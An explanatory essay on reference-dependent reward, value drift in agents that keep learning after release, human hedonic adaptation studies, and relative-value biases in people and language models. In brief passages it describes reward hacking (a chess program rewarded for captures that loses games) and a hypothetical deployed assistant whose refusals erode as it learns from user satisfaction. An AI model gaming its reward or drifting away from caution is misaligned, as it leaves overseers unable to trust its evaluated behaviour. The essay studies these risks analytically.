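# Reference-dependent reward and value drift in agents that keep learning

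## Reward, reference points and the meanings of drift

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and uses it to change its behaviour. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robots and language models this way. Reference dependence is the idea, from psychology and economics, that people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point, such as last year's pay, and that this point shifts as they get used to things. Many reinforcement-learning methods similarly compare each reward with a running average or a prediction that changes with experience. Some of these comparisons only make learning faster, but others change what the agent ends up pursuing. If the agent keeps learning while people use it, such a change can build up over a long time.

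### One learning step

For example, a robot might carry coffee from a kitchen to an office by either the left or the right corridor. The reward for a trip is a score from 0 to 10, higher when the coffee arrives sooner. For each corridor, the robot stores a value estimate, its learned prediction of the total future reward from going that way. The estimates are 4 for the left and 5 for the right. Its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, is to take the corridor with the higher estimate, apart from an occasional random choice so that it keeps trying both. It turns right, but someone has left a trolley there, so the coffee arrives late and the reward is 2. The delivery ends the task, so there is no later reward, and the prediction error is 2 − 5 = −3.

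The robot then corrects its estimate part of the way. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, give the general form of the correction:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (target − old estimate)

With a step size of 0.5 and the reward of 2 as the target, the estimate for the right corridor falls to 5 + 0.5 × (−3) = 3.5. That is below 4, so the robot turns left on the next trip.

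The step size also determines how quickly past rewards lose influence. If it stays constant, the estimate becomes a weighted average of all rewards so far, plus a fading contribution from the initial guess. At a step size of 0.5, the latest reward has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. Sutton and Barto recommend a constant step size when the environment keeps changing, because an average that weighted all rewards equally would respond more and more slowly. So even the simplest learner has a standard of comparison that changes with experience.

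### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

Most agents have to care about more than the next reward. The usual device is discounting: a reward that arrives k steps ahead counts for γ^(k−1) times its size, where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts in full on the next step and for about 3.5 if it comes ten steps after that. The prediction error now has to include what lies ahead:

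prediction error = reward + γ × (value estimate of the next situation) − old estimate

Suppose the right corridor leads to a second kitchen, and the robot's estimate of what it can still earn from there is 2. The late coffee then gives an error of 2 + 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −1.2, so the estimate for turning right falls only from 5 to 4.4, and the robot keeps turning right.

An episodic task, such as a game of chess or a run through a maze, ends and then starts again. A continuing task, such as controlling an industrial process, has no natural end, and without discounting, its rewards can add up to infinity. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. An alternative to discounting is to maximise the average reward per step over the long run, which is the goal Naik (2024) sets for long-lived agents.

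The effect of subtracting something from the reward depends on whether the task ends. In a continuing task with discount factor γ, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every situation under every policy, so no ranking changes. But in a maze with a reward of −1 per step until the agent escapes, a ten-step route totals −10 and a twenty-step route −20, so the agent learns to escape quickly. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the twenty-step route now beats the ten-step route, and the best policy is never to leave.

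### Gains, losses and the same pay cheque

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made reference points central to prospect theory, their 1979 model of how people choose between risky options. A reference point is the level against which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss. A value function then converts the gain or loss into subjective worth. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) restated the function's shape as concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains. Because of the curvature, each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. The steeper slope for losses represents loss aversion, which means that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size.

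Suppose Ana and Ben both start jobs that pay 3,000 a month. Ana used to earn 2,500 and Ben 3,500. If each judges the new salary against the old one, Ana gains 500 and Ben loses 500, and Ben's loss affects him more than Ana's gain affects her. If losses counted exactly double (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), Ben would need a gain of 1,000 to offset his loss, ignoring the curvature of the value function. His disappointment may fade as 3,000 becomes normal, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Ana may have hoped for 4,000. That would be her aspiration level, a reference point that marks what counts as good enough, and her new salary falls 1,000 short of it.

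Ben's disappointment and the robot's prediction error both come from subtracting an expectation from an outcome, but the result plays a different role in each case. The robot uses its error to correct an estimate, and the error tends towards zero as the estimate improves. The robot does not choose corridors to produce large errors. In prospect theory, a person weighs the gain or loss itself when choosing.

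### Where a comparison can enter

A learning rule can itself compare each reward with a reference point. Some methods store a numerical preference for each action instead of a value estimate, and they raise or lower these preferences according to whether the reward was above the average so far. If the average is 5, a reward of 7 makes the chosen action more likely next time and a reward of 3 makes it less likely. The average is a baseline, a quantity the rule subtracts from the reward to reduce noise. Sutton and Barto show that a baseline that does not depend on the chosen action leaves the expected update unchanged but affects how much the updates vary, and so how fast the agent learns. Reward centering similarly subtracts an estimate of the average reward from each reward before the agent learns from it.

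A designer can also build the comparison into the reward. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, did this on purpose, to ask why people might have evolved to get used to things and to compare. They separated the task's own payoff, r, which they call the objective reward, from the subjective reward that the agent actually learns from:

subjective reward = w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − Q) + w₃ × (r − ρ)

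Q is the agent's current value estimate for the action it took, ρ is an aspiration level that the designer supplies, and the three weights lie between 0 and 1. With all weights at 1, a payoff of 6, an estimate of 5 and an aspiration of 8, the agent learns from a reward of 6 + 1 − 2 = 5. When the estimate rises to 9, the same payoff gives a reward of 6 − 3 − 2 = 1.

The aspiration term subtracts a constant, which by the earlier arithmetic is harmless in a continuing task and can do damage in one that ends. The expectation term is stranger. Set w₁ and w₂ to 1 and drop the aspiration. Offer the agent a choice between an action that pays 4 and ends the task, and one that pays nothing now but leads to 6 on the next step. An ordinary learner with γ = 0.9 values these at 4 and 5.4, and waits for the 6. In the agent with the expectation term the estimates settle at 4 and 2.7, and it takes the 4.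 Subtracting the estimate from its own target works out the same as cutting the discount rate from γ to γ/(1 + w₂), here from 0.9 to 0.45. The expectation has long since stopped moving, and the agent is still more short-sighted than it would otherwise have been. (A designer following Dubey and colleagues would not pick those weights for this task, because they searched for the weights that brought in the most task payoff.)

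Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, goes further and considers an agent whose whole objective is its expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the errors still to come. That sum equals the true value of a situation minus the agent's estimate of it. As long as the estimate is frozen or changes slowly, maximising this difference is the same as maximising value. As the estimate approaches the true value, the difference goes to zero. An agent that has fully learned a maze therefore has no reason to run it again, whereas a value-maximising agent would repeat the winning run for as long as the game allowed.

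The comparison can also be made by whoever gives the reward. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns from users as they accept, reject or correct its suggestions. In spring, a user might accept any code that runs. By autumn she might expect working code and accept only code that comes with tests, so a working suggestion without tests that once earned a 1 would now earn a 0. Neither the assistant's learning rule nor its reward formula contains a reference point, and a programmer who inspected both would find no change.

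### What can move

People use "drift" loosely for almost any change in a learning system, which runs together at least three different things.

Value estimates change all the time, as they are supposed to, even when the goal stays the same. Sutton and Barto give the example of a driver who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip home. Rain raises the estimate to 40 minutes, a clear highway cuts it to 35, a slow truck puts it back to 40, and the driver gets home after 43.

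Behaviour can change over time, or differ between agents, while the reward stays the same. In another of the textbook's examples, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 per step and −100 for going over the edge, and makes a random move one time in ten. A method called Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge, and occasionally falls off. A method called Sarsa, whose updates take the random moves into account, learns a longer path further from the edge. If the share of random moves is gradually reduced to zero, both methods settle on the same path, so the earlier difference need not reflect different attitudes to danger, though an observer might interpret it that way.

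Value drift is a lasting change in the objective that an agent's behaviour promotes. The coffee robot that avoids the right corridor because of a trolley has not drifted. If the trolley is moved and the robot tries the corridor a few times, it will go back to using it. A robot that drops cups because of a worn wheel has lost skill. But suppose the robot used to wait for the payoff of 6, and after months of learning it takes the quicker payoff of 4 every time, although it has tried both options often enough to know both payoffs. This is value drift, because the robot's behaviour now promotes quick payoffs over large ones, and better information would not bring the old behaviour back.

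Reward hacking, which is different from drift, means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Such a program can have the wrong objective from the start and never drift.

The user who starts to insist on tests is a harder case. On one description, the assistant promotes her approval in both spring and autumn, and only its estimate of what earns approval has changed. On another, it used to promote working code and now promotes tested code. Both descriptions fit everything it has done for her. They imply different behavior only when her approval and good code diverge, for instance if she begins to approve of tests that check nothing, so evidence about drift has to come from such situations.

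### Learning after release

How much of this can happen depends on when the model learns. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, developers usually train a language model, freeze it, evaluate it and then release it. Freezing keeps the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fixed while people use it. Developers may collect feedback during that time, but it affects the weights only when they train a new version, which they can test before release. Users' shifting standards can still influence the model this way, one version at a time.

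With continual learning, the weights are no longer frozen. The imaginary coding assistant updates its weights on live feedback, so the model people use in month six differs from the one they used in month one and from the one the evaluators approved. In January 2026 the Initiative wrote that frontier models were not yet learning continually at scale.

A system can also carry experience forward without changing its weights, by storing notes or past conversations and reading them back as input. The Initiative uses "continual learning" only for weight changes, but a broader definition that includes stored memory suits this subject better, because both can change what a system does from one month to the next. They differ most in how easily someone can undo the change. An operator can delete a harmful note, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a single learned pattern from the weights. Learning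 new things also tends to overwrite old ones in the weights, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. This could weaken the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, since it is stored in the same weights.

In one of the Initiative's scenarios, which it offers without data, users push back when the assistant refuses a request, and most of those who push back have legitimate reasons. A model that learns from their satisfaction refuses less and less. It may have become better at estimating who is asking, or its behaviour may have come to promote user satisfaction at the expense of caution. The refusal rate falls in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them. For the robot, the user and the assistant, we need evidence of which shifting reference points alter the agent's objective and which change only the speed or route by which the agent pursues it.

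## Studies of people after changes in income, health and work

*Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) describes the classical version of the hedonic treadmill theory, in which a person's well-being inevitably returns to a baseline, called the set point, after any change in circumstances. In this view, the reference point eventually adjusts to any salary, injury or marriage. The study that people usually cite for the theory is small and nearly fifty years old.

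### Lottery winners

Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman (1978), in *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims*, interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and 22 controls. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the controls at 3.82, a statistically insignificant difference. The accident victims averaged 2.96. The winners also took less pleasure than the controls in ordinary events such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. Gershman still cites the winners' scores as an example of how quickly people become desensitised to reward.

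People misinterpret the study's results for accident victims. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, point out that the original authors found the victims significantly less happy than the controls and took this as evidence against full adaptation. The original authors were surprised only that the victims still rated themselves above the midpoint of the scale.

The comparison with the winners included too few people to settle much. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1, which is my assumption, the difference between the two groups of 22 would have a margin of error of about 0.6 either way. A similar standard deviation would lead to the same conclusion.

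The winners could have been anywhere from 0.4 points less happy than the controls to 0.8 points happier. Each person also gave only one interview, after the event, so even a bigger sample could not have measured adaptation, which is a change within a person over time. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, note that people who become paraplegic may have been happier than average beforehand, because outgoing people do more things that risk spinal injury. If so, an ordinary score after the accident could hide a large and permanent fall in happiness.

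Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini had much better lottery data. According to the Swedish Institute for Social Research's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, they surveyed 3,334 Swedish lottery players in 2016, 5 to 22 years after the draws. Just over 400 of them had won at least 1.5 million kronor. Since chance picks the winners, players who won little or nothing make a fair comparison group. The large winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect had not faded after ten years. Most still had a good part of the money, and many had cut their working hours. They also rated themselves slightly happier, but the difference was not statistically significant.

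So the classical treadmill does not hold for life satisfaction after a large win. It may still hold for happiness, which Lindqvist thinks has more to do with how people feel at the moment. The winners were much more satisfied with their finances, but no more satisfied with their health or friendships.

### The same people, year after year

Panel studies interview the same people every year, so they have data from before an event as well as after it. Clark and colleagues used a German panel from 1984 to 2003, with over 130,000 yearly ratings of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. For each year after an event such as a wedding, they estimated how far people's satisfaction was from their own level in other years. These yearly effects should be about equal if people never adapt, and the later ones should be indistinguishable from zero if people adapt completely.

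The table gives Clark and colleagues' estimates in points on the 0–10 scale. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level.

| Event | Men, first year | Men, 2–3 years | Men, 5+ years | Women, first year | Women, 2–3 years | Women, 5+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | +0.31* | +0.02 | −0.08 | +0.39* | −0.01 | −0.16* |
| Divorce | −0.07 | +0.21 | +0.56* | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.30* |
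| Widowhood | −1.02* | −0.27 | +0.31* | −1.02* | 0.00 | +0.32* |
| Birth of a child | +0.06 | −0.16* | −0.06 | +0.18* | −0.20* | −0.05 |
| Layoff | −0.25* | +0.01 | +0.06 | −0.14* | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Unemployment | −0.76* | −0.59* | −0.52* | −0.53* | −0.34* | −0.15 |

Clark and colleagues conclude that people adapt fully to every change they studied except unemployment. Men who stay out of work are at least as dissatisfied in the fifth year as in the first. Women may recover somewhat after four years, but that estimate is based on only 33 yearly responses.

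People get over the shock of losing a job, but being out of work continues to hurt them. This is why the layoff row shows recovery and the unemployment row does not. The unemployment row follows people who are still out of work. The layoff row includes people who have found new jobs, and the calculation adjusts separately for income and current employment.

The divorce figures are less trustworthy. Satisfaction starts to fall long before a divorce, by about half a point for men in the final year of marriage, and the baseline used to measure recovery includes those bad years. Some of the apparent recovery may be the end of an unhappy marriage. The figures for widows have the same problem, because their satisfaction was already half a point lower in the year before their husbands died.

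Other analyses of panel data suggest that people adapt to loss slowly or incompletely. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* summarises work by Richard Lucas and colleagues in which recovery from a spouse's death took about seven years and may have remained incomplete. Recovery after the onset of a disability was slow and possibly never complete, particularly when the disability was severe. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years and found that people who had lost their jobs did not, on average, return to their earlier level of satisfaction even after they found work again. This is hard to reconcile with a reference point that only tracks current circumstances, because these people were employed again.

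Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012), in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, pooled 188 publications covering 65,911 people. According to *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being*, the meta-analysis found that widowhood, divorce and unemployment brought lasting declines, while the gains from marriage and childbirth did not last. By contrast, *Buffering Effects of Physical Activity on Negative Life Events–Life Satisfaction Dynamics* (2026) found that events such as bereavement, serious illness and victimisation did not predict a fall in satisfaction over two-year intervals in the German panel. But it combines these events, so quick recovery from one could mask slow recovery from another.

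On balance, people seem to adapt fully to marriage, usually in two or three years. The rise in well-being after a new child also disappears. Men adapt only slightly to unemployment and women at best partially, while people adapt partially to severe disability. People clearly recover a good deal after widowhood and divorce, but whether the recovery appears complete depends on the method and on which earlier years are used as the baseline.

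Averages can also hide lasting differences between people. Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2003) found in *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* that, on average, people drifted back towards their baseline happiness after marrying or losing a spouse, but those who had reacted most strongly at first were still far from it years later. Marriage could therefore have an average effect of zero even if it left some people lastingly happier and others lastingly less happy.

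### Have feelings changed, or only the answers?

These findings all rely on people's answers to a survey question, and a "7" has no fixed meaning. Fabian argues in *Adaptation or Scale-Norming?* that people may respond to a shock by using the scale differently. If someone answers 7 before a spinal injury and 7 again five years after it, she may feel as good as she did before, or she may feel worse and now use 7 to mean something like "good, considering".

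Research on income has the same ambiguity. In 1971 Bernard van Praag asked people what monthly income they would call bad, sufficient or good, and those who had earned more in the past named larger sums. He called this preference drift. The answers are a very direct measure of a moving reference point, but they don't show whether the higher earners enjoyed a given sum less or had only become stricter about the word "good".

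Prati and Senik put the two possibilities into formulas, which in words are:

treadmill: answer = report(feeling(circumstances, reference point))

rescaling: answer = report(feeling(circumstances), reference point)

A higher reference point could make people feel worse, or it could make them rate the same feeling lower. Both effects can produce the same series of answers, and Prati and Senik say that no study has definitively separated them. They also see no reason why both couldn't happen at once.

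Rankings can help here because they do not depend on what the numbers on a rating scale mean to each person. In *Are They Really That Happy?* (2008), Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues asked 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither to rate the quality of life in 25 conditions, from dandruff to quadriplegia. Patients placed their own disease higher in the order than the others did, though overall they used the scale in much the same way. More generous use of the scale would not explain this difference, because it would raise all of the patients' ratings and leave the order unchanged.

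That means general leniency can't be the whole explanation, but the patients may have been lenient towards their own illness alone, which would also move it up the list. Like the 1978 study, this one is cross-sectional, so it can't show that the patients had changed. They might have known all along what healthy people get wrong about diabetes.

Researchers can also use people's memories to estimate how much their happiness and their scales have changed, as Prati and Senik do. Suppose a woman rated her life 7 in 2020 and 7 again in 2025, but now rates her life in 2020 as a 6. If she remembers the feeling correctly and judges both years by today's standard, she has become happier and her scale has moved. If the whole scale has shifted upwards, her present 7 corresponds to an 8 on the 2020 scale. If the bottom has stayed fixed and the scale has stretched upwards, it corresponds to 7 × 7/6, or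 about 8.2.

When applied to American surveys from 1959 to 2008, this correction turns a flat trend in happiness into a substantial rise, roughly in step with national income. It also makes the effect of having a child positive rather than negative. But the method assumes rescaling from the outset. The economist Richard Easterlin explained the same mismatch differently. He argued that when people are asked about the past, they recall what they earned, not how they felt, and judge that income by what they want now. On his account, the woman was just as happy in 2020 and has misremembered it.

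An earlier test by Prati and Senik gives some reason to trust both people's memories of their satisfaction and their consistency in using the scale. *Shifts in subjective well being scales* describes how they showed members of a German panel nine drawings of how satisfaction might have changed over the years and asked which one fitted their own life. The choices matched the panel's recorded answers very closely. The simpler explanation is that people remembered accurately and used the scale consistently, though it is also possible that they did neither and the two errors happened to cancel out.

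*Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) uses life events, rather than people's memories, to test whether their use of the rating scale has changed. If losing a spouse hurts as much as it did thirty years ago but changes people's answers less, each point on the scale must now represent a larger change in how they feel. In about 650,000 German observations from 1991 to 2022, the average immediate effect of five events, including bereavement, separation and unemployment, fell by about 35%. Harrison adjusts for age and for how common each event is, since unemployment may hurt less where many people are out of work. He cannot rule out that some of these events have become easier to bear.

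Even taken at face value, a stretch of that size over three decades is far too slow to explain why the effect of marriage vanishes within three years. It could do so only if people quickly changed how they rate their lives after a wedding but, apparently, not after losing a job. This seems to me the best reason to think that much of the adaptation in the panels is real, though it isn't proof.

 

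### What people do

Behaviour offers evidence that does not pass through an answer scale. Economists who study it mostly build on Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), who in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* wrote a person's utility as

utility = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

Here c is what the person gets, r is the reference point, m is the ordinary value of an outcome, and μ is a gain–loss function that is steeper for losses than for gains. Kőszegi and Rabin take r to be what the person recently expected. If she was unsure, the formula averages over the outcomes she thought possible, weighted by their probabilities.

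In the earlier example, Ben's pay fell from 3,500 to 3,000. If m is the amount of money itself, and losses count double and gains once, his utility in the first month is 3,000 − 2 × 500 = 2,000. Once he expects 3,000, the second term is zero and his utility is 3,000. He has adapted only partly, because his utility would be 3,500 if he were used to earning 3,500. The formula therefore predicts a lasting effect, similar to the Swedish winners' permanent increase in satisfaction. Full adaptation, as with marriage, would require the first term to count for almost nothing.

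DellaVigna, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Reference-Dependent Job Search*, tested a version in which r is a person's average income over a recent period. It predicts an unusual pattern in which people search hard just after losing a job, because their benefits are well below the income they are used to, and search less as they get used to the lower income. They search harder again as a benefit cut approaches, and gradually ease off after it.

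In 2005 Hungary replaced a single level of unemployment benefit with two steps, higher for the first 90 days and lower afterwards, while keeping overall generosity about the same. People left unemployment at a higher rate shortly before benefit cuts and especially after them. A standard model, in which job seekers consider only future income, has difficulty explaining the rise after a cut, because they would already have known the cut was coming. A reference-dependent model, in which job seekers compare their income with a reference point based on roughly the last half year of income, fitted the data substantially better.

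As these job seekers got used to living on benefits, their reference point moved and they put less effort into finding work. A new cut in benefits brought the effort back. The formula behind their choices stayed the same, so this is not value drift.

The reference point moves much faster for taxi drivers. Economists had long disagreed about whether drivers work towards a daily income target and go home early on good days. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, found that a driver who has just had an unexpectedly good run is more likely to stop, but the same windfall earlier in the shift has much less effect. If the target were fixed, a dollar would count equally towards it whenever the driver earned it. Thakral and Tô suggest that the target rises after unexpected earnings, with a lag, so that by evening it already includes the morning's extra money.

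## Choice experiments with people and language models

Economists have to infer a taxi driver's target from when he stops work. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set every payoff, decide what people see next to it, and ask how they feel straight afterwards. This makes it easier to separate how an outcome feels from how it affects later choices.

### Happiness from one gamble to the next

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked 26 people to choose 150 times between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble. Each person started with £20 and, after every two or three choices, moved a slider to show how happy they were. They finished with £28.51 on average, but their happiness did not rise with their earnings. Their ratings averaged 60 out of 100 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could be due to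 chance.

The equation that best fitted the ratings was, in words:

happiness = constant + w₁ × certain payments + w₂ × expected values of gambles + w₃ × prediction errors

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff, which is also the expectation used in the prediction error. Each term adds up past trials, but for the average person, each new trial multiplied the influence of earlier events by 0.61. A pound won five trials ago counts for 0.61⁵, or about 8%, of a pound won just now, which is how people could get steadily richer without getting happier.

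All three weights were positive, and w₃ was larger than w₂. Suppose, for illustration, that w₂ is 3 and w₃ is 6. A gamble that pays £2 or nothing at even odds has an expected value of £1, and a win adds 3 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 9 points of happiness. If the chance of winning is nine in ten, the expected value is £1.80 and a win adds only 3 × 1.8 + 6 × 0.2 = 6.6 points.

In this equation, happiness depends on more than the prediction error. Because w₂ is positive, a promising gamble raises happiness by itself, and Rutledge and colleagues found this even when they hid the outcome. The equation also doesn't include adaptation to a steady income. If someone took a certain £1 on every trial, their happiness would rise to about 2.6 × w₁ above the constant and stay there. Rutledge and colleagues suggest that people would adapt if their expectations could catch up with a lasting change in rewards, but they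 kept the rewards in their task stable, so they did not test this.

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, equate an artificial agent's happiness with its prediction error. They prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. They also tested the definition on happiness ratings from 18,420 volunteers who had played a version of Rutledge's game on their phones. It explained 41% of the variation in the median player's ratings, against 47% for Rutledge's equation and 46% for a model based on accumulated reward alone. Daswani and Leike call the comparison inconclusive. The expected reward in the game was close to zero, so the rewards and prediction errors were nearly equal.

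Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, varied the size of a reward independently of its probability. Only surprises about the probability helped people learn the task, and only those surprises affected their happiness. But people also considered the size of the reward when choosing. So people's happiness can depend on how outcomes compare with a changing expectation, while their choices still take into account how much they will get.

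### Learning in pairs, choosing across them

Psychologists use bandit tasks to test whether comparisons also distort choices. A person chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results. In the learning phase, the options always appear in the same pairs. A transfer test then presents them in new pairs without showing the results, so people's choices depend on what they learned in the first phase.

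In *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) use a choice task adapted from one that Hayes and Douglas Wedell gave to people. It has eight slot machines in four pairs, with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. Each machine's payoffs vary by only about a dollar, so the better machine in a pair nearly always pays more.

The transfer test might pair the $21 machine with the $18 machine for the first time. In almost every earlier round, the $21 machine paid less than its old partner, while the $18 machine paid more than its own. Someone who remembers roughly what each machine paid will pick the $21 machine, but someone who remembers only which machines paid more than their partners will pick the $18 machine and give up $3. According to Hayes and colleagues, people in the original study often made this mistake, and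 in one case preferred a machine that paid $15 less on average.

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, tested 60 people on pairs that differed much more in their stakes. Two pairs offered gains and two offered losses, of either €1 or 10 cents. The better option in each pair gave the good result three times in four, and the worse option one time in four. Their average payoffs, in cents, were:

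| Pair | Better option | Worse option |
|---|---|---|
| Win €1 or nothing | +75 | +25 |
| Win 10 cents or nothing | +7.5 | +2.5 |
| Lose 10 cents or nothing | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| Lose €1 or nothing | −25 | −75 |

In the transfer test, people chose the option worth 7.5 cents 71% of the times it appeared, but the option worth 25 cents only 41%. They also chose the better of the small-loss options more often than the worse of the small-win options, although the first lost money on average and the second earned money. These percentages cover many pairings, but Bavard and colleagues found the same reversals when people chose directly between the two options.

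They explain the pattern with two adjustments. Reference-point centering shifts the scale, so that losing nothing in a loss pair counts as a success. Range adaptation stretches or shrinks the scale to fit the stakes, so that 10 cents counts for as much in its own pair as €1 does in another. With both adjustments at full strength, the good result in every pair is worth 1 and the bad result 0. The model that best fitted people's choices mixed this relative value with the absolute payoff. People kept some sense of the actual sums, but not enough to choose well between options from different pairs.

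The adjustments help as long as the options stay in their original pairs. A learner that recorded only absolute payoffs would see a difference of 50 cents between the options in the big-win pair and 5 cents in the small-win pair. With the same sensitivity to money in both, it would choose far less reliably in the small-win pair. People did choose a little less accurately when the stakes were small, but simulations of the purely absolute learner exaggerated the gap. People also learned to avoid losses as well as they learned to seek gains. Bordeaux Neurocampus, a French neuroscience centre, reports that rats also encode value relatively, and that this distorts their choices in a similar way.

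### Why people might compare

One explanation is that the brain can distinguish only a limited number of levels of value and has to spread them over the range of values available. This is an example of efficient coding. Suppose a person can tell apart ten levels between the worst outcome and the best. If the scale runs from 0 to €1, each level covers 10 cents, and payoffs of 2.5 and 7.5 cents both fall in the lowest one. If the scale runs from 0 to 10 cents, the same payoffs are five levels apart. Resetting the scale makes it easier to choose within a pair, but a person who remembers only an option's level, and not the scale it came from, will make mistakes when the options are paired differently.

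Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, apply this kind of reasoning to happiness as a whole. They model happiness as an instrument for ranking possible actions and find that evolution would favour one with a benchmark that adapts to a person's current opportunities. Getting used to one's own past and comparing oneself with one's peers are special cases, since the past and peers both give information about what is within reach. In the model, happiness keeps returning to its long-run average, and what evolution selects for stays fixed as the benchmark moves. Dubey and colleagues take up the same idea with simulated agents.

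*Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* (Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel, 2025) offers a simpler account without rescaling. Wagner and colleagues argue that people tend to repeat what they have often done before. The best option in a pair is also the one people choose most during learning, so by the transfer test they have a habit of choosing it. On this account, people choose the 7.5-cent option because they have picked it dozens of times and have mostly passed over the 25-cent option.

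Wagner and colleagues separated the effects of habit and value by varying how often people saw each pair of options. The better option in each of two pairs gave a reward 70% of the time, but its partner was almost as good in one pair and much worse in the other. When both pairs appeared 30 times, 73% of people preferred the 70% option that had had the much worse partner, as earlier studies would suggest. Only 29% preferred it in another task, where the pair with similar options appeared 50 times and the other pair 30 times. In a third task, people had chosen the best option of each pair about equally often, and they then split evenly between those two options, although one gave a reward 76% of the time and the other 60%.

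Rescaling alone has trouble explaining the reversal, because extra rounds should make an estimate more accurate without making the option look better. But the options in that comparison paid the same, so people lost no money by preferring the familiar one. The even split did cost people money, though that result came from only 30 people. Older data strengthen the case for habit. Wagner and colleagues fitted their model to nine new tasks and six published datasets, including those of Bavard and colleagues, and it outperformed every version of rescaling they tried.

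Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, suggest instead that people give themselves a small reward for picking the best option available. As they put it, getting $1 feels much better when the alternative was nothing than when it was $10. In one of their datasets, the evidence slightly favoured range adaptation, which best described 52% of participants, against 45% for their own intrinsic-reward model. Wagner and colleagues also tested the intrinsic-reward model and found that habit did better.

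These accounts predict many of the same choices, but they disagree about what people want. If people rescale, they still want as much money as possible but have kept a poor record of where to find it. If they act from habit, they may have an accurate record and fail to use it. Only Molinaro and Collins's account makes the comparison part of the goal, so that a person would give up some money for the satisfaction of having chosen the winner. The transfer test alone can't decide between these accounts. Wagner's reversal makes me think that habit explains much of what people choose, at least in simple tasks like these.

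### The same test on language models

A language model can do a bandit task without any change to its weights. The experimenter writes the results so far into the prompt, asks for a choice, adds the new results, and asks again. If the choices improve as the list of results grows, researchers call this in-context learning.

In their first study, Hayes and colleagues gave the eight-machine task to four models in December 2023 and January 2024. Two of them, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, learned it well enough for a transfer test. GPT-4 Turbo tended to choose the $18 machine over the $21 machine, and made similar mistakes with other pairs that were $3 apart. Llama was closer to guessing. When Hayes and colleagues also listed the dollar difference between each result and the other machine's, both models showed a strong bias. Llama then chose the $33 machine over the $18 machine in only 6 of 30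 runs.

Poor memory doesn't easily explain this bias, because the prompt contained every past payoff and a model only had to average a few numbers. Habit doesn't easily explain it either, because the prompt listed what both machines had paid but not which one the model had picked, so there were no past choices to repeat. The layout of the results mattered more, at least for GPT-4 Turbo. When Hayes and colleagues put each machine's payoff on its own line, which made the pairs harder to see, GPT-4 Turbo's bias almost disappeared. Llama's stayed about the same.

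A larger study followed in March and April 2024. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025), in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, adapted five bandit tasks from human studies, including the one by Bavard and colleagues. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a preview version of GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, with and without explicit comparisons in the prompt. At 30 runs for each combination, this came to 1,200 runs. The averages were:

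| | Plain list of results | With explicit comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the learning phase | .746 | .815 |
| Accuracy in the transfer test | .771 | .734 |
| Rate of choosing the option that had usually won its pair | .698 | .829 |
| Weight on relative value (ω) | .109 | .257 |

As in people, explicit comparisons helped the models with the original choices but hurt them on new ones. The average fall in transfer accuracy is small, partly because a past winner is often the right choice anyway. In the eight-machine task, the past winner pays more in 10 of the 16 possible pairings of a past winner with a past loser, so a perfect player would choose the past winner 62.5% of the time. With explicit comparisons, the models did so 92.6% of the time. They showed a significant bias in two of the five tasks with the plain list and in four with comparisons.

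The last row of the table comes from a formula much like the one for people:

learned value of a payoff = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

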